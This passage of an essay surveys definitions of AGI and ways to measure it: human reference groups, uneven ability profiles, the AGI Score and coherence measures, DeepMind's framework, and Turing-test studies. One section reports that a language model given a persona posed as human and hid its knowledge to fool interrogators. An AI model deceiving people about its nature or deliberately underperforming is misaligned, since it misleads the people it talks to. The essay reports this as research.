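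People who agree on the charter's wording can still disagree on whether a machine meets it. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disputed a claim by the writer Dean Ball that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 satisfied OpenAI's definition. Cotra replied that the model could not yet do a number of useful things that people do, such as run a profitable vending machine. One failed task cannot refute a claim about *most* work, but Cotra also argued that AI agents still lagged behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory, which could affect a large share of jobs. She also noted that different people read phrases like "virtually all" in massively different ways. The table above suggests how much this can matter, since going from "most" to "nearly all" cuts the share of people who pass from 48 percent to 14 percent even in the more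 lenient version.

### A threshold that openly excludes everyone

Some writers openly set the bar above every individual. In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre defines "full" AGI as a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and that can also learn new skills and apply them in new fields. This is a version of the best-human-per-task standard, with "top expert" in place of the single best person. Aguirre acknowledges that the threshold is very high, writing, "No human has this type of intelligence". He says a large group of top experts would have it if they could be combined. He asks readers to imagine the ten most capable people they know of, merged into one person who also speaks 100 languages, never tires and works for less than the minimum wage.

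Aguirre distrusts the phrase "human level" for two reasons. People differ so much at any given kind of mental work that there is no single level to match. Intelligence also has many dimensions, which may be related quite differently in machines than in people. He therefore names several grades of AI, each meant to mark a point where its effects on society would change. "Human-competitive" AI does a broad range of tasks at an average level, and "expert-competitive" AI does most tasks as an expert would. He reserves "superintelligence" for a system that far surpasses the combined expertise of humanity.

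Aguirre's lower grades still have some of the vagueness he complains about. His text puts human-competitive systems at the level of a "typical professional", while his table puts them at the "average human level". These levels are nearly the same for following a recipe but very different for reading a chest X-ray, which an average human can't do.

Still, Aguirre's definition clearly sets a higher standard for full AGI than the abilities of an ordinary person. He says he is following common usage in the modern literature, which is partly right, since the charter's definition also sets a higher standard. Hendrycks and colleagues are an exception, because they compare the machine with a well-educated adult.

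### The case for a definition that most people would pass

In 2025 a writer on an AI discussion forum argued that a definition of general intelligence is a bad one if it excludes most humans. People are the standard example of general intelligence, so the writer thought any reasonable definition has to include at least the average person. On this view, requiring a machine to do anything that any human can do on a computer means requiring genius, because some humans are as capable as Einstein, even though it sounds like a requirement for normal ability. Critics can then call AGI the human-level milestone and say it is a long way off because machines have not reached a level that almost no humans reach. The writer also thought that demanding definitions left the public badly prepared for what was coming.

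The proposal was to keep the word AGI for abilities in the ordinary human range and to divide that range into grades:

- "Baby AGI" can solve problems that are new to it at a level well inside the human range, even if below average.
- "Weak AGI" reasons as well as an average person but may lack other things that people have, such as long-term memory, perception or the ability to keep learning.
- "Strong AGI" can do everything that the average person can do on a computer.
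- "ASI" covers any system that can do everything that the smartest humans can do. It is "weak" if it equals the best people and "strong" if it is far above them.

The writer believed that by 2025 baby AGI had existed for no more than two years and weak AGI had almost arrived. The label ASI starts lower in this scheme than in the usual definition of superintelligence. The writer defended this on practical grounds, arguing that a machine equal to the best humans at everything might, if it had the wrong goals, be about as dangerous as one far beyond them, so one label could serve for both.

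Aguirre's grades and these ones cover much the same range, but the names do not line up.

| What the system can do | Forum proposal | Keep the Future Human |
|---|---|---|
| Solve new problems at a below-average human level | Baby AGI | No separate grade |
| Reason like an average person, with gaps elsewhere | Weak AGI | No separate grade |
| Work at the level of an average person | Strong AGI | Human-competitive, or "weak" AGI |
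| Do most tasks like an expert | No separate grade | Expert-competitive, or "partial" AGI |
| Do nearly everything like a top expert | Weak ASI | "Full" AGI |
| Go far beyond all of humanity's experts | Strong ASI | Superintelligence |

"Weak AGI" even appears in both schemes with different meanings.

The forum argument is strongest at its starting point. A definition of general intelligence that leaves out nearly every person is odd in a similar way to a definition of "mammal" that leaves out dogs. Other forum members answered that a useful definition should exclude most humans, because only a few people do the important things that humanity does. That reply concerns the purpose of the term, and it does not show that "human-level" is a good description of a bar most humans fail to meet.

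The argument also has a weakness. Strong AGI must do *everything* that the average person can do. If "the average person" means the median score on each task, the arithmetic of Ana, Ben and Chloe applies, and the great majority of people would not qualify as strong AGIs. The writer might instead mean the easier tasks that nearly everyone can do, such as summarising a conversation or booking a train. Most people would pass that test, but it doesn't cover skilled work, so a machine could pass without being able to hold down a specialist job.

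Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue along similar lines in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in Nature, and conclude that current language models already are AGI. Erika Johnson, reporting on the comment for the University of California, San Diego, where all four authors work, quotes Eddy Keming Chen on the "common misconception" that AGI must know everything and solve every problem, when "no individual human can do that". Chen and colleagues judge general intelligence by accumulating evidence, as people do with one another. They count basic literacy and adequate conversation as weak evidence, gold-medal performance at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields as stronger evidence, and revolutionary scientific discoveries as stronger still. They judge that leading models have reached the middle tier.

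If nobody can do every cognitive task, then failing at some task cannot by itself show that a machine lacks general intelligence. This argument works well against a standard that requires a machine to match the best human at each task, but not against a critic who points to something nearly all people can do, such as storing new long-term memories. The things ordinary people can't do are mostly things they never learned, such as Korean or calculus, and they could learn many of them with time, whereas a machine that cannot learn from last week's mistakes could not fill its gaps this way.

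### Attempts to repair the typical-human standard

One problem with using the median person is that they have never tried most things. Most people in the world do not know the rules of chess, so a machine that could not play at all would match the median, which few people would accept. In a reply to the 2025 proposal, another forum member suggested requiring a machine to do every computer task at the level of the median human *after a month of training*. In symbols, the mark for task t becomes the median over i of s_i(t, one month), the skill person i would have after practising t for a month.

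If the person has a month to learn, the comparison can include chess, since a month is long enough to become a passable beginner. It can also include tasks that depend on local knowledge, such as a company's own filing rules, which no outsider could know on the first day.

A month of training is too short a test for professions that take years to learn. After a month of medical training, the median person still could not diagnose much, and after a month of Korean could not translate a contract. The standard for the most demanding professions would fall almost to zero, and a machine could meet it while being useless at them. The original writer therefore preferred "appropriate" training, which the machine would also receive if it needed it. But the appropriate training for a surgeon takes many years, and many people would never finish it. If those who drop out are not counted, the machine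 is compared with the median qualified surgeon. This is the rule Morris and colleagues already use, since they compare systems only with adults who have the relevant skill.

Training does not remove the problem of "every task" either. A person who spent a month on each of 1,500 jobs would need 125 years, and would forget the early ones long before finishing. Allowing training works much better if the test gives each candidate one unfamiliar task, a month to learn it, and then a new task. Many people would do reasonably well at that, but the number who scored above the median every time would depend on how strongly the ability to learn one thing correlates with the ability to learn another. The test would also show whether the machine can improve by practising, which the ordinary version can miss. It would need a rule about what counts as equal training, though, because a person might see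 a few hundred examples in a month of practice, while a machine may have read millions of related documents before the month began.

A simpler repair is to replace "every task" with "most tasks", as Morris and colleagues do. In the three-person example, Ana, Ben and Chloe each reach the median on two tasks out of three, so all of them now pass. None of them passes the best-human-per-task standard even with this change, because each holds only one record. Of all the changes considered here, this one does the most to let typical people meet the typical-human standard. However, it also lets a machine pass while failing completely at a minority of tasks. Somebody also has to decide which tasks go on the list, because if most of them are puzzles, a machine could pass by solving those and still fail at the tasks that matter.

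Another option is to compare the machine's total score with that of the median person. Half of all people pass this test by definition. But a machine that scored 100 in translation, 100 in bookkeeping and 0 in chess would average 67 and beat all three people. Whether it should count as AGI depends on how much its score in chess matters.

### "Human" has no fixed reference group

Any definition that compares machines with people depends on which people supply the scores. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that this is unclear, and that "human-level intelligence" therefore cannot define anything precisely. People differ by culture, education, upbringing and the tools available to them. There is also no agreed list of tasks, method of combining abilities into one score, or budget of time and equipment. Majumdar adds that even a representative human would not be general in any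 formal sense, because people are good at what their surroundings have prepared them for and fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for a machine. Majumdar concludes that "human-level" is a "sociological comparison" and not a definition.

Whether a machine outperforms the typical human can depend on which humans it is compared with. Suppose that half of all adults finished secondary school, and that a machine beats 30 percent of those who finished and 90 percent of those who did not. It then beats 60 percent of all adults, so it is better than the typical adult but worse than the typical adult who finished school.

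*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends comparing machines with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, because many real-world tasks need knowledge that people usually get from schooling. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) complain in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that many studies use whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students or online workers.

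Romero and colleagues would compare machines with the world's population. Their scale gives each question a level L = −log_B(p), where p is the share of humanity that would answer it correctly. If the base B is 10, one person in ten can answer a question at level 1, and one in a hundred can answer one at level 2. A machine's score then corresponds to a share of humanity, and nobody has to decide where "human level" begins.

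Since nobody has tested a random sample of the world's population, Romero and colleagues had language models estimate p from the results of existing tests and a description of who took them. To check the method, they gave the models the results of one subgroup, such as younger people, and had them predict the results of everyone who took the test. The predictions were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points on a set of public reasoning tests, but by 12 to 16 points on school mathematics and science questions from many countries. On the school questions, the subgroups' raw results had a correlation of about 0.83 with the full results, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 for the models' predictions. The method is therefore weakest where countries differ most, which matters because a world standard depends on getting those differences right.

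Even a perfect estimate would leave open whom to count and when to measure them. The world population includes babies and people whose abilities have declined with age, and the largest countries dominate it. The typical person's abilities also improve as schooling spreads, so a machine that stayed the same could fall from above the median to below it.

The human score also depends on which tools people are allowed to use. The DeepMind framework would give people and machines the same instructions and the same access to outside tools, which seems fair but is complicated by the spread of AI. More than a billion people now use AI, and the most realistic example of an office worker in 2026 may be one with an AI model open in another window. If the people in the sample can use AI, every improvement in the machine can also raise the score it has to beat. Without AI, they would be working in a way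 that is becoming less common.

Majumdar is right that "human-level" alone does not set a definite standard, but the remedy Majumdar proposes for "AGI", which is to specify a set of tasks, a way of scoring them and a budget of resources, also works for "human". A standard such as "above the median of adults with a secondary education, on at least 18 of these 20 tasks, without internet access" is still a sociological comparison, but anyone with the money to run the test could check it.

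## Uneven abilities and definitions that allow no weak spot

A standard that requires a machine to match people on every ability is very hard to meet, even if it specifies exactly which people to compare the machine with. AI systems have an *uneven ability profile*, which researchers often call "jagged". Their skills are far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. One Useful Thing, a newsletter about AI, gave an early example from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, which could make good medical diagnoses but got simple mathematics wrong.

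Under a *no-weak-spot requirement*, a system that is below human level in any ability is not AGI. If abilities stay uneven as they improve, the first system to meet this requirement will have just reached human level in its weakest ability and will be far above it in most others.

### How the weakest ability sets the date

Suppose a machine has three abilities, measured on a scale where a human scores 100. It scores 200, 150 and 60, and each score grows by 10 percent a year. The weakest ability reaches the human mark after t years, where

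60 × 1.1^t = 100, so t = ln(100/60) / ln(1.1) ≈ 5.4

| | At the start | After 5.4 years |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest ability | 200 | 333 |
| Middle ability | 150 | 250 |
| Weakest ability | 60 | 100 |
| Average | 137 | 228 |

Judged by its average ability, the machine would have been called human-level at the start, but it takes more than five years to meet a definition that allows no weak spot. By then, it is more than three times as good as a person at one thing and two and a half times as good at another.

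Faster progress brings the date forward but leaves the machine just as lopsided. If all three abilities grew by 20 percent a year, the wait would be 2.8 years, and the two stronger scores would again be 333 and 250. Developers could instead concentrate on the weakest ability. If it grew by 20 percent a year and the others by 10, the machine would qualify after 2.8 years with scores of 261, 196 and 100. Even if the two strong abilities stopped improving, their scores would still be 200 and 150. No percentage growth can raise an ability that starts at zero.

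The example works only if "twice as good as a human" means something. It does for reading speed, but whether it does for judgement or tact is much less clear.

The point dates back to at least September 2014, when Katja Grace made it in *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a set of notes for people reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Grace (2014) argued that if "human-level" means at least as good as a human at each of many mental skills, the first such machine will in practice be much better than a human at many of them, and so might seem "very super-human". The post included a diagram captioned as an example of how the first "human-level" AI might surpass humans in many ways. The diagram also appears under the heading "'Human-level' is superhuman" in AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014), a reference page since updated.

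Grace considered a looser meaning, "competitive with a human", which would let a machine make up for missing skills with superhuman ones. However, companies already paid more for some machines than for a person, so a microscope might count as superhuman. Grace therefore kept the strict meaning but warned that predictions about human-level AI might come true before any machine technically reached that level. One reader commented that a system with serious deficiencies could still be extremely dangerous, so checking whether it can do everything a person can is the wrong way to look for danger.

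### A test with ten parts

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues turned the idea of matching a well-educated adult into a scored test. They based it on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which comes from factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the theory's three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. One standard version has sixteen broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and built ten domains from the rest.

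Each domain is worth 10 points, divided among narrower skills, and the AGI Score is the total.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around limited flights | 0 | 7 |
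| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what was discussed yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **AGI Score** | | **27** | **57** |

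The test is a list of skills, not a fixed set of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted evaluators to use the best questions available at the time and to vary the wording, since companies sometimes train their models on material very similar to the tests. The drawback is that two people can grade the same model differently.

Of the 30 points that separate the two models, 7 came from reasoning and 6 each from mathematics and auditory processing. GPT-5 still scored zero on visual reasoning and on avoiding *hallucinations*, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Its worst domain was long-term memory storage, where a model has to recall things like the gist of a film seen last weekend or a formatting rule taught earlier in the week.

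A system counts as AGI only if it scores 100, which requires full marks in all ten domains because each is worth at most 10 points. Strong domains can offset weak ones only in scores below 100. A system that could prove new theorems would get the same 10 points for mathematics as one that could reliably do school algebra and calculus. Aguilera Briones also reads the definition as requiring parity across the whole profile.

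Full marks would also be hard for a person to get. Sample questions cover the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, the goals of the Congress of Vienna and the use of contrapposto (a way of posing the body) in ancient sculpture. Many graduates would miss at least one. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100 represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, and that a college degree is not enough. Their definition is meant to describe human-level AI, but an ordinary well-educated adult might not meet it.

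In August 2026 the website that Hendrycks and colleagues made for their definition still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, gave a 50 percent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. He later said that newer models had made him more confident. A score above 95 is easier to reach than 100, because a system could get it while missing almost half of the points for long-term memory storage.

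### The same scores under different rules

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a total score can hide a serious failure. They describe an imaginary system that scores 90 overall but 0 on long-term memory storage. It would have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the score for each domain along with the total. The table below compares this system with the two real models under several rules, with each domain rescaled from 0 to 100.

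| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | System with amnesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten domains | 27 | 57 | 90 |
| Lowest domain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Domains at 40 or above | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Domains at 50 or above | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Domains at 90 or above | 0 | 3 | 9 |

Anyone who judged systems by their lowest domain would conclude that nothing had improved between 2023 and 2025, and that the system with amnesia was no better than GPT-4. GPT-5 would qualify as AGI if the definition required a score of at least 40 in most domains, but would miss by one domain if it required 50.

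Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the plain average because it lets strength in one domain make up for complete failure in another. His alternative uses a family of averages:

M_p = ((1/n) × Σ s_i^p)^(1/p)

Here s_i is the score in domain i, n is the number of domains, and p controls how much a weakness counts. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down further, toward the lowest score. For two abilities at 100 and 25, the result is 62.5 at p = 1, 50 as p approaches 0 (the geometric mean), and 40 at p = −1 (the harmonic mean). Fourati averages the results over p from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-4 gets 7 and GPT-5 gets 24. The system with amnesia would get about 38, compared with its ordinary average of 90.

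These numbers depend heavily on how zeros are handled. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, however good the other scores are, so Fourati replaced zeros with a floor of one millionth of full marks. GPT-5's geometric mean was then 16. With a floor of 1 percent it would have been about 39, although hardly anyone could notice the difference between a memory that works one time in a million and one that works one time in a hundred. Fourati also points out that 24 is closer than the plain average to GPT-5's results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. This is weak support, because there is no reason to expect percentages on two such different scales to match.

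The same model can also score differently depending on how abilities are divided up. The standard list of broad human abilities has one entry for "long-term storage and retrieval", which Hendrycks and colleagues split into two domains. If they had kept it as one, GPT-5's lowest domain score would have been 20 out of 100 instead of 0, and its average over the nine domains would have been 61.

### Could the test reject a general system?

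Shortly after the definition came out, a critic on an online forum asked whether it meant that *some* AGIs would score 100 or that *all* of them would. The claim about some AGIs is easy to accept but doesn't give a usable test, because a system could score low and still be an AGI. The critic thought the claim about all AGIs was false. In Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, each member of an alien species is about as clever as a wolf, but four or five of them together form a single mind as intelligent as a person. A machine built from separate parts might be intelligent in a similar way, and it would fail a test that switched off some of the parts.

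This worry applies to existing systems too, because the test excludes some of their parts. Developers make up for a model's poor long-term memory by giving it a long *context* (the text it can take into account at one time) or by letting it search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create an illusion of generality. Long contexts take a lot of computation and don't hold weeks of experience, and searching a database is not the same as learning from what happened. The critic asked why the same reasoning did not exclude *chain of thought*, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Chain of thought also uses a strength in writing to make up for a weakness in reasoning, yet GPT-5 was allowed to use it in the test.

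The critic is right that being a workaround doesn't by itself disqualify a method, since people rely on diaries and shopping lists. It is better to ask whether the workaround does the job. If a system with a store of notes can apply in June what somebody taught it in March, as reliably as a colleague would, then a zero for memory reflects how it is built rather than what it can do. If the notes fill up or the system never looks at the right one, the low score is fair.

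Google DeepMind's March 2026 framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommends testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because the brain also consists of connected modules and because companies often don't disclose how their systems work. The DeepMind researchers admit that this approach has drawbacks. If a system can search the internet during a history test, for example, the test no longer measures what the system remembers.

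The framework has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Evaluators would use private tests checked by an independent party.

The human mark on DeepMind's test is the median of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which is easier to reach than full marks on the 2025 test. DeepMind's researchers left speed out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they want to measure it separately. A very capable but slow machine could therefore do well on DeepMind's test and still lose up to 10 points on the 2025 test.

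The framework sets no overall pass mark, but the researchers hypothesise that a system with a significant weakness in any faculty will be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. They say this still needs evidence, and at publication they had profiled only imaginary systems. The announcement of *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties that existing tests covered worst: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

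### Strange intelligence

Two philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, think the search for the right way to combine the scores cannot succeed. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to list them or decide how much each should count. A system might have an intelligence of 3.56 under one model and a very different number under another that is about equally plausible.

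Human abilities are also an odd choice for a neutral standard. People learn languages easily but struggle with abstract logic, and they cannot sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. On this view, judging a language model by its performance at human tasks is a little like a dolphin judging people by how well they communicate with echolocation.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the usual human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence" and AI's pattern "strange intelligence". They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who argued that language models would have to be "dumbed down" in some respects to match an ordinary person. AI may therefore never pass through a humanlike stage. The machine in the growth example never does, because it reaches twice the human level in one ability while still below the human level in another.

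AI systems that work differently from people should make different kinds of mistakes. Researchers can alter a picture in ways that people cannot see and cause an image-recognition program to label it wrongly. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people don't notice, which weakens critics' claim that such failures prove the programs understand nothing. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the same caution to impressive results. A high score on an IQ test may be evidence of a person's other abilities, because those abilities tend to go together in people, but they need not go together in a machine.

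This is a strong argument against reading much into any single number, including the AGI Score, but it does not rule out every comparison. If one system is at least as good as another at everything and better at some things, it ranks higher however much weight each task gets. A no-weak-spot requirement uses this kind of comparison, so it avoids the problem of weights, though somebody still has to choose the list of abilities. The drawback is that when a system is ahead on some tasks and behind on others, the requirement shows only that it fails.

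### A gap that affects many tasks

An inability to keep learning causes trouble in almost any job where this month's work builds on last month's, while mistaking a strawberry for a poodle does so in a few image tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against drawing conclusions from failure on one task or a small range of tasks, so their argument does not cover an inability to keep learning. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest parts.

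*Continual learning* means gaining new knowledge and skills from experience and keeping them. Developers normally stop changing a model's *weights*, the numbers that store what it learned in training, before they release it. After release, the model can use new information in its context, but it loses that information when the context fills up or the session ends, unless a separate system stores it. *Continual Learning*, a 2025 article, gives the example of a home robot that cannot remember which plants it watered last week.

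Suppose a new employee starts out half as productive as an AI system and improves by 2 percent a week, while the system doesn't improve. The employee catches up after 35 weeks (ln 2 / ln 1.02). An employer who compared them on the first day would choose the system, but one who needed the work done for five years might choose the person. Weak rhythm or a poor singing voice would rarely change that choice, yet the 2025 test gives auditory processing 10 points, the same as long-term memory storage.

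In 2025, Khoja and Hiscott reviewed GPT-5's gaps and judged that ordinary research and engineering could probably close all of them except the lack of continual learning. They thought continual learning needed a breakthrough about as large as the step to the first "reasoning" models in 2024, but smaller than the invention behind modern language models.

Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* argued in early 2026 that AI still fell short of AGI. AI systems were already superhuman at some cognitive tasks but worse than almost all humans at others, including learning from experience beyond about a week's worth of context. They also struggled with projects that took more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom. Some people replied that the raw intelligence was there and only needed the right software around it. Todd answered that some of the weaknesses looked like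 missing skills, and that if nobody had built the right software, AGI did not exist yet.

In March, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* said in a footnote that many current systems learned only during training or within their context. It is unclear how much the gap had narrowed by late 2026. GPT-5, which scored zero for memory storage, dates from August 2025, and DeepMind listed learning among the faculties that lacked good tests. A convincing test would also be slow, because evaluators would have to teach a system something, give it weeks of other work, and then check whether it could still use what it had learned.

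## Tests that lose their standing once a machine passes them

Even a convincing test of long-term learning might not end the argument, because people have tended to stop trusting tests of machine intelligence once a machine passed them. In this pattern, called the *AI effect*, people treat an ability as a sign of intelligence until a machine acquires it, then decide that the ability was mechanical all along and replace it with a harder one. If this happens often enough, the standard can rise above what people can do, though it doesn't have to, since the new ability may be hard for machines but easy for people.

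### Chess, Go and conversation

For much of the twentieth century, many people regarded chess as a test of thinking. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program built only for chess would beat everyone, because a program that good would need general intelligence. In 1997 Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat Kasparov. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, chess then suddenly became less important in discussions of intelligence. Hofstadter has since argued that people redefine "real intelligence" whenever machines gain an ability that once seemed uniquely human.

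Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess, replaced it as the harder test. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world's best players between 2015 and 2017. Stanford psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed how people talked about these wins. Santoro told Simmons (*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, 2023) that people often seemed defensive and turned the conversation to what AI could not yet do.

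Chess and Go programs could beat most people long before they beat the champions. In both games, the milestone that drew attention was a win over the best human player, so the standard was above ordinary ability from the start.

Alan Turing's imitation game comes closer to testing ordinary ability, because any fluent adult can play the human's part. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) used a simplified version in which a participant talked for five minutes with either a person or a machine. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for real people and 22 percent for ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

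The original game is harder for the machine, because the interrogator talks to a person and a machine at the same time and can compare them. Jones and Bergen ran this version in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers. Each participant played eight rounds, sometimes as the interrogator and sometimes as the human "witness". The interrogator exchanged typed messages with both witnesses for up to five minutes, then said which one was human. The analysis covered 1,023 games.

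Some of the language models received only short instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of a shy 19-year-old who liked internet culture, used some slang and usually replied in fewer than five words. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
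| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

In a Turing test that pits a machine against a person, a machine that nobody could tell from a person would be judged the human in 50 percent of games. GPT-4.5 with a persona was judged the human in 73 percent, and the real people it played against in only 27 percent. The model fitted the interrogators' idea of a human better than the real people did, but this doesn't mean it was more human than they were.

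The persona worked partly by hiding the model's abilities, with an instruction not to have "expansive world knowledge". Interrogators were especially likely to be right when they judged a witness human because the witness lacked knowledge. Knowing too much could reveal that a witness was a machine, so to pass, a machine sometimes had to perform below its ability.

Turing imagined interrogators asking about subjects like arithmetic and chess. In Jones and Bergen's study, only 12 percent of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning, while 61 percent included small talk about topics like jobs and daily activities. Jones and Bergen suggest that, because computers are now so good at logic and numbers, people may have come to see social intelligence as the hardest human trait to imitate. If so, the AI effect changed what interrogators looked for, even though the rules of the game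 stayed the same.

"Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test" concludes that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems and does not directly measure intelligence. That is a fair reading of the data, and critics had said for decades that human judges were too easy to fool. But the conclusion also means the best-known test of machine intelligence lost much of its authority around the time machines began to pass it. According to Scientific American, GPT-4.5's result barely made the news.

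### Whether people really move the bar

Santoro and Monin tested the idea experimentally in *The AI Effect* (2023). They listed twenty human attributes. AI shares ten of them, such as using logic, using language and remembering things, and the other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humor, being moral and having relationships. About 800 people then read an article about either the AI revolution or trees, and rated how essential each attribute was to being human.

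People who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than people who had read about trees did. Santoro and Monin report four such experiments, with nearly 5,000 participants, in their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. In one, just telling people that AI was improving produced the same result.

The researchers were surprised that participants did not rate the shared attributes as less essential. Santoro told Simmons that people "didn't say logic is less central to human nature" even though humans were no longer the best at it. The experiments therefore support the last step of the AI effect, in which people give more weight to what machines lack, but not the step before it, in which they give less weight to what machines have gained.

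*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a downgrade. In the first experiment, 80 people read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of *agency*, the capacity for thought and action. Another 80 read that robots' agency was still low, and 80 read nothing. Everyone then rated seven abilities, including planning and communication, on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans).

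The average rating was 4.65 in the first group, 5.20 in the second and 5.01 in the third. Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, was 0.59 between the first two groups, which read different texts. It was 0.46 between the first group, which read about high agency, and the third, which read nothing. If ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.46 means that a random person from the first group would give a lower rating than a random person from the third about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. A second experiment with 350 people also found a drop.

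However, the scale Xu and colleagues used makes this result hard to compare with Santoro and Monin's. Someone who has just read that robots can plan might move from 5 to 4 because planning now seems essential for robots too, even if they still think it matters just as much for people. Santoro and Monin asked only about being human and found no drop.

Other studies found more varied reactions. *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2024) found that language models did not affect all the attributes people consider uniquely human in the same way. *AI-induced dehumanization* found that when machines had social and emotional skills, participants saw a humanlike mind in them and then judged actual people as less human, which is close to the opposite of protecting human uniqueness.

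The clearest evidence of a double standard comes from art, because researchers can change a picture's label without changing the picture. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* reports an experiment with a representative sample of 709 Americans. Participants saw two randomly chosen paintings and rated the first as less creative, and worth less money, if it was labeled as AI-made. They also rated the second painting, which was always labeled as human-made, as more creative if the first had been labeled as AI-made. In another experiment, described in the preprint *Moving the Goal Posts*, people rating a human-made sculpture gave more weight to criteria that apply less to AI if they had first evaluated an AI-made one.

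No participants in these experiments judged whether a machine was intelligent or had reached AGI, and none were studied both before and after a machine passed a test. Santoro and Monin collected their data before ChatGPT was released. The experiments make the AI effect more believable as an explanation for arguments about AGI, but they don't show how much of the disagreement it explains.

### An inflated picture of people

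Someone can also set the bar too high by overestimating people. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this *anthropofabulation*, a blend of "anthropocentrism" and "confabulation". Buckner introduced the term in 2013 while writing about animal minds, and later applied it to machine learning. For example, a researcher might assume that people solve a problem by careful reasoning, and deny that an animal understands it because the animal relies on simple cues. The comparison is unfair if people mostly rely on simple cues too.

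Monin gave a similar example to Simmons. People often dismiss an AI advance as "just mimicry and pattern matching", but people also learn by imitation, and their thinking is full of biases and shortcuts.

Turing made a related complaint in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society in 1947, three years before he published the imitation game. He asked for "fair play for the machines". A mathematician who blunders while trying a new technique gets another chance, he said, but people would probably show a machine no mercy. He argued that if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent. He added that human mathematicians have had years of training, so it would be unfair to expect a machine to do well without any.

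This principle counts against Gary Marcus's comparison of AGI with a calculator, which nobody would buy if it were only better than the average person. It is reasonable to want a product to be infallible, but nobody requires that of an intelligent person. Fair play does not, however, excuse a machine for mistakes that people rarely make. Measuring how often people make them requires a *human baseline*, the score of a stated group of people on the same test as the machine.

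### Exams that most people fail

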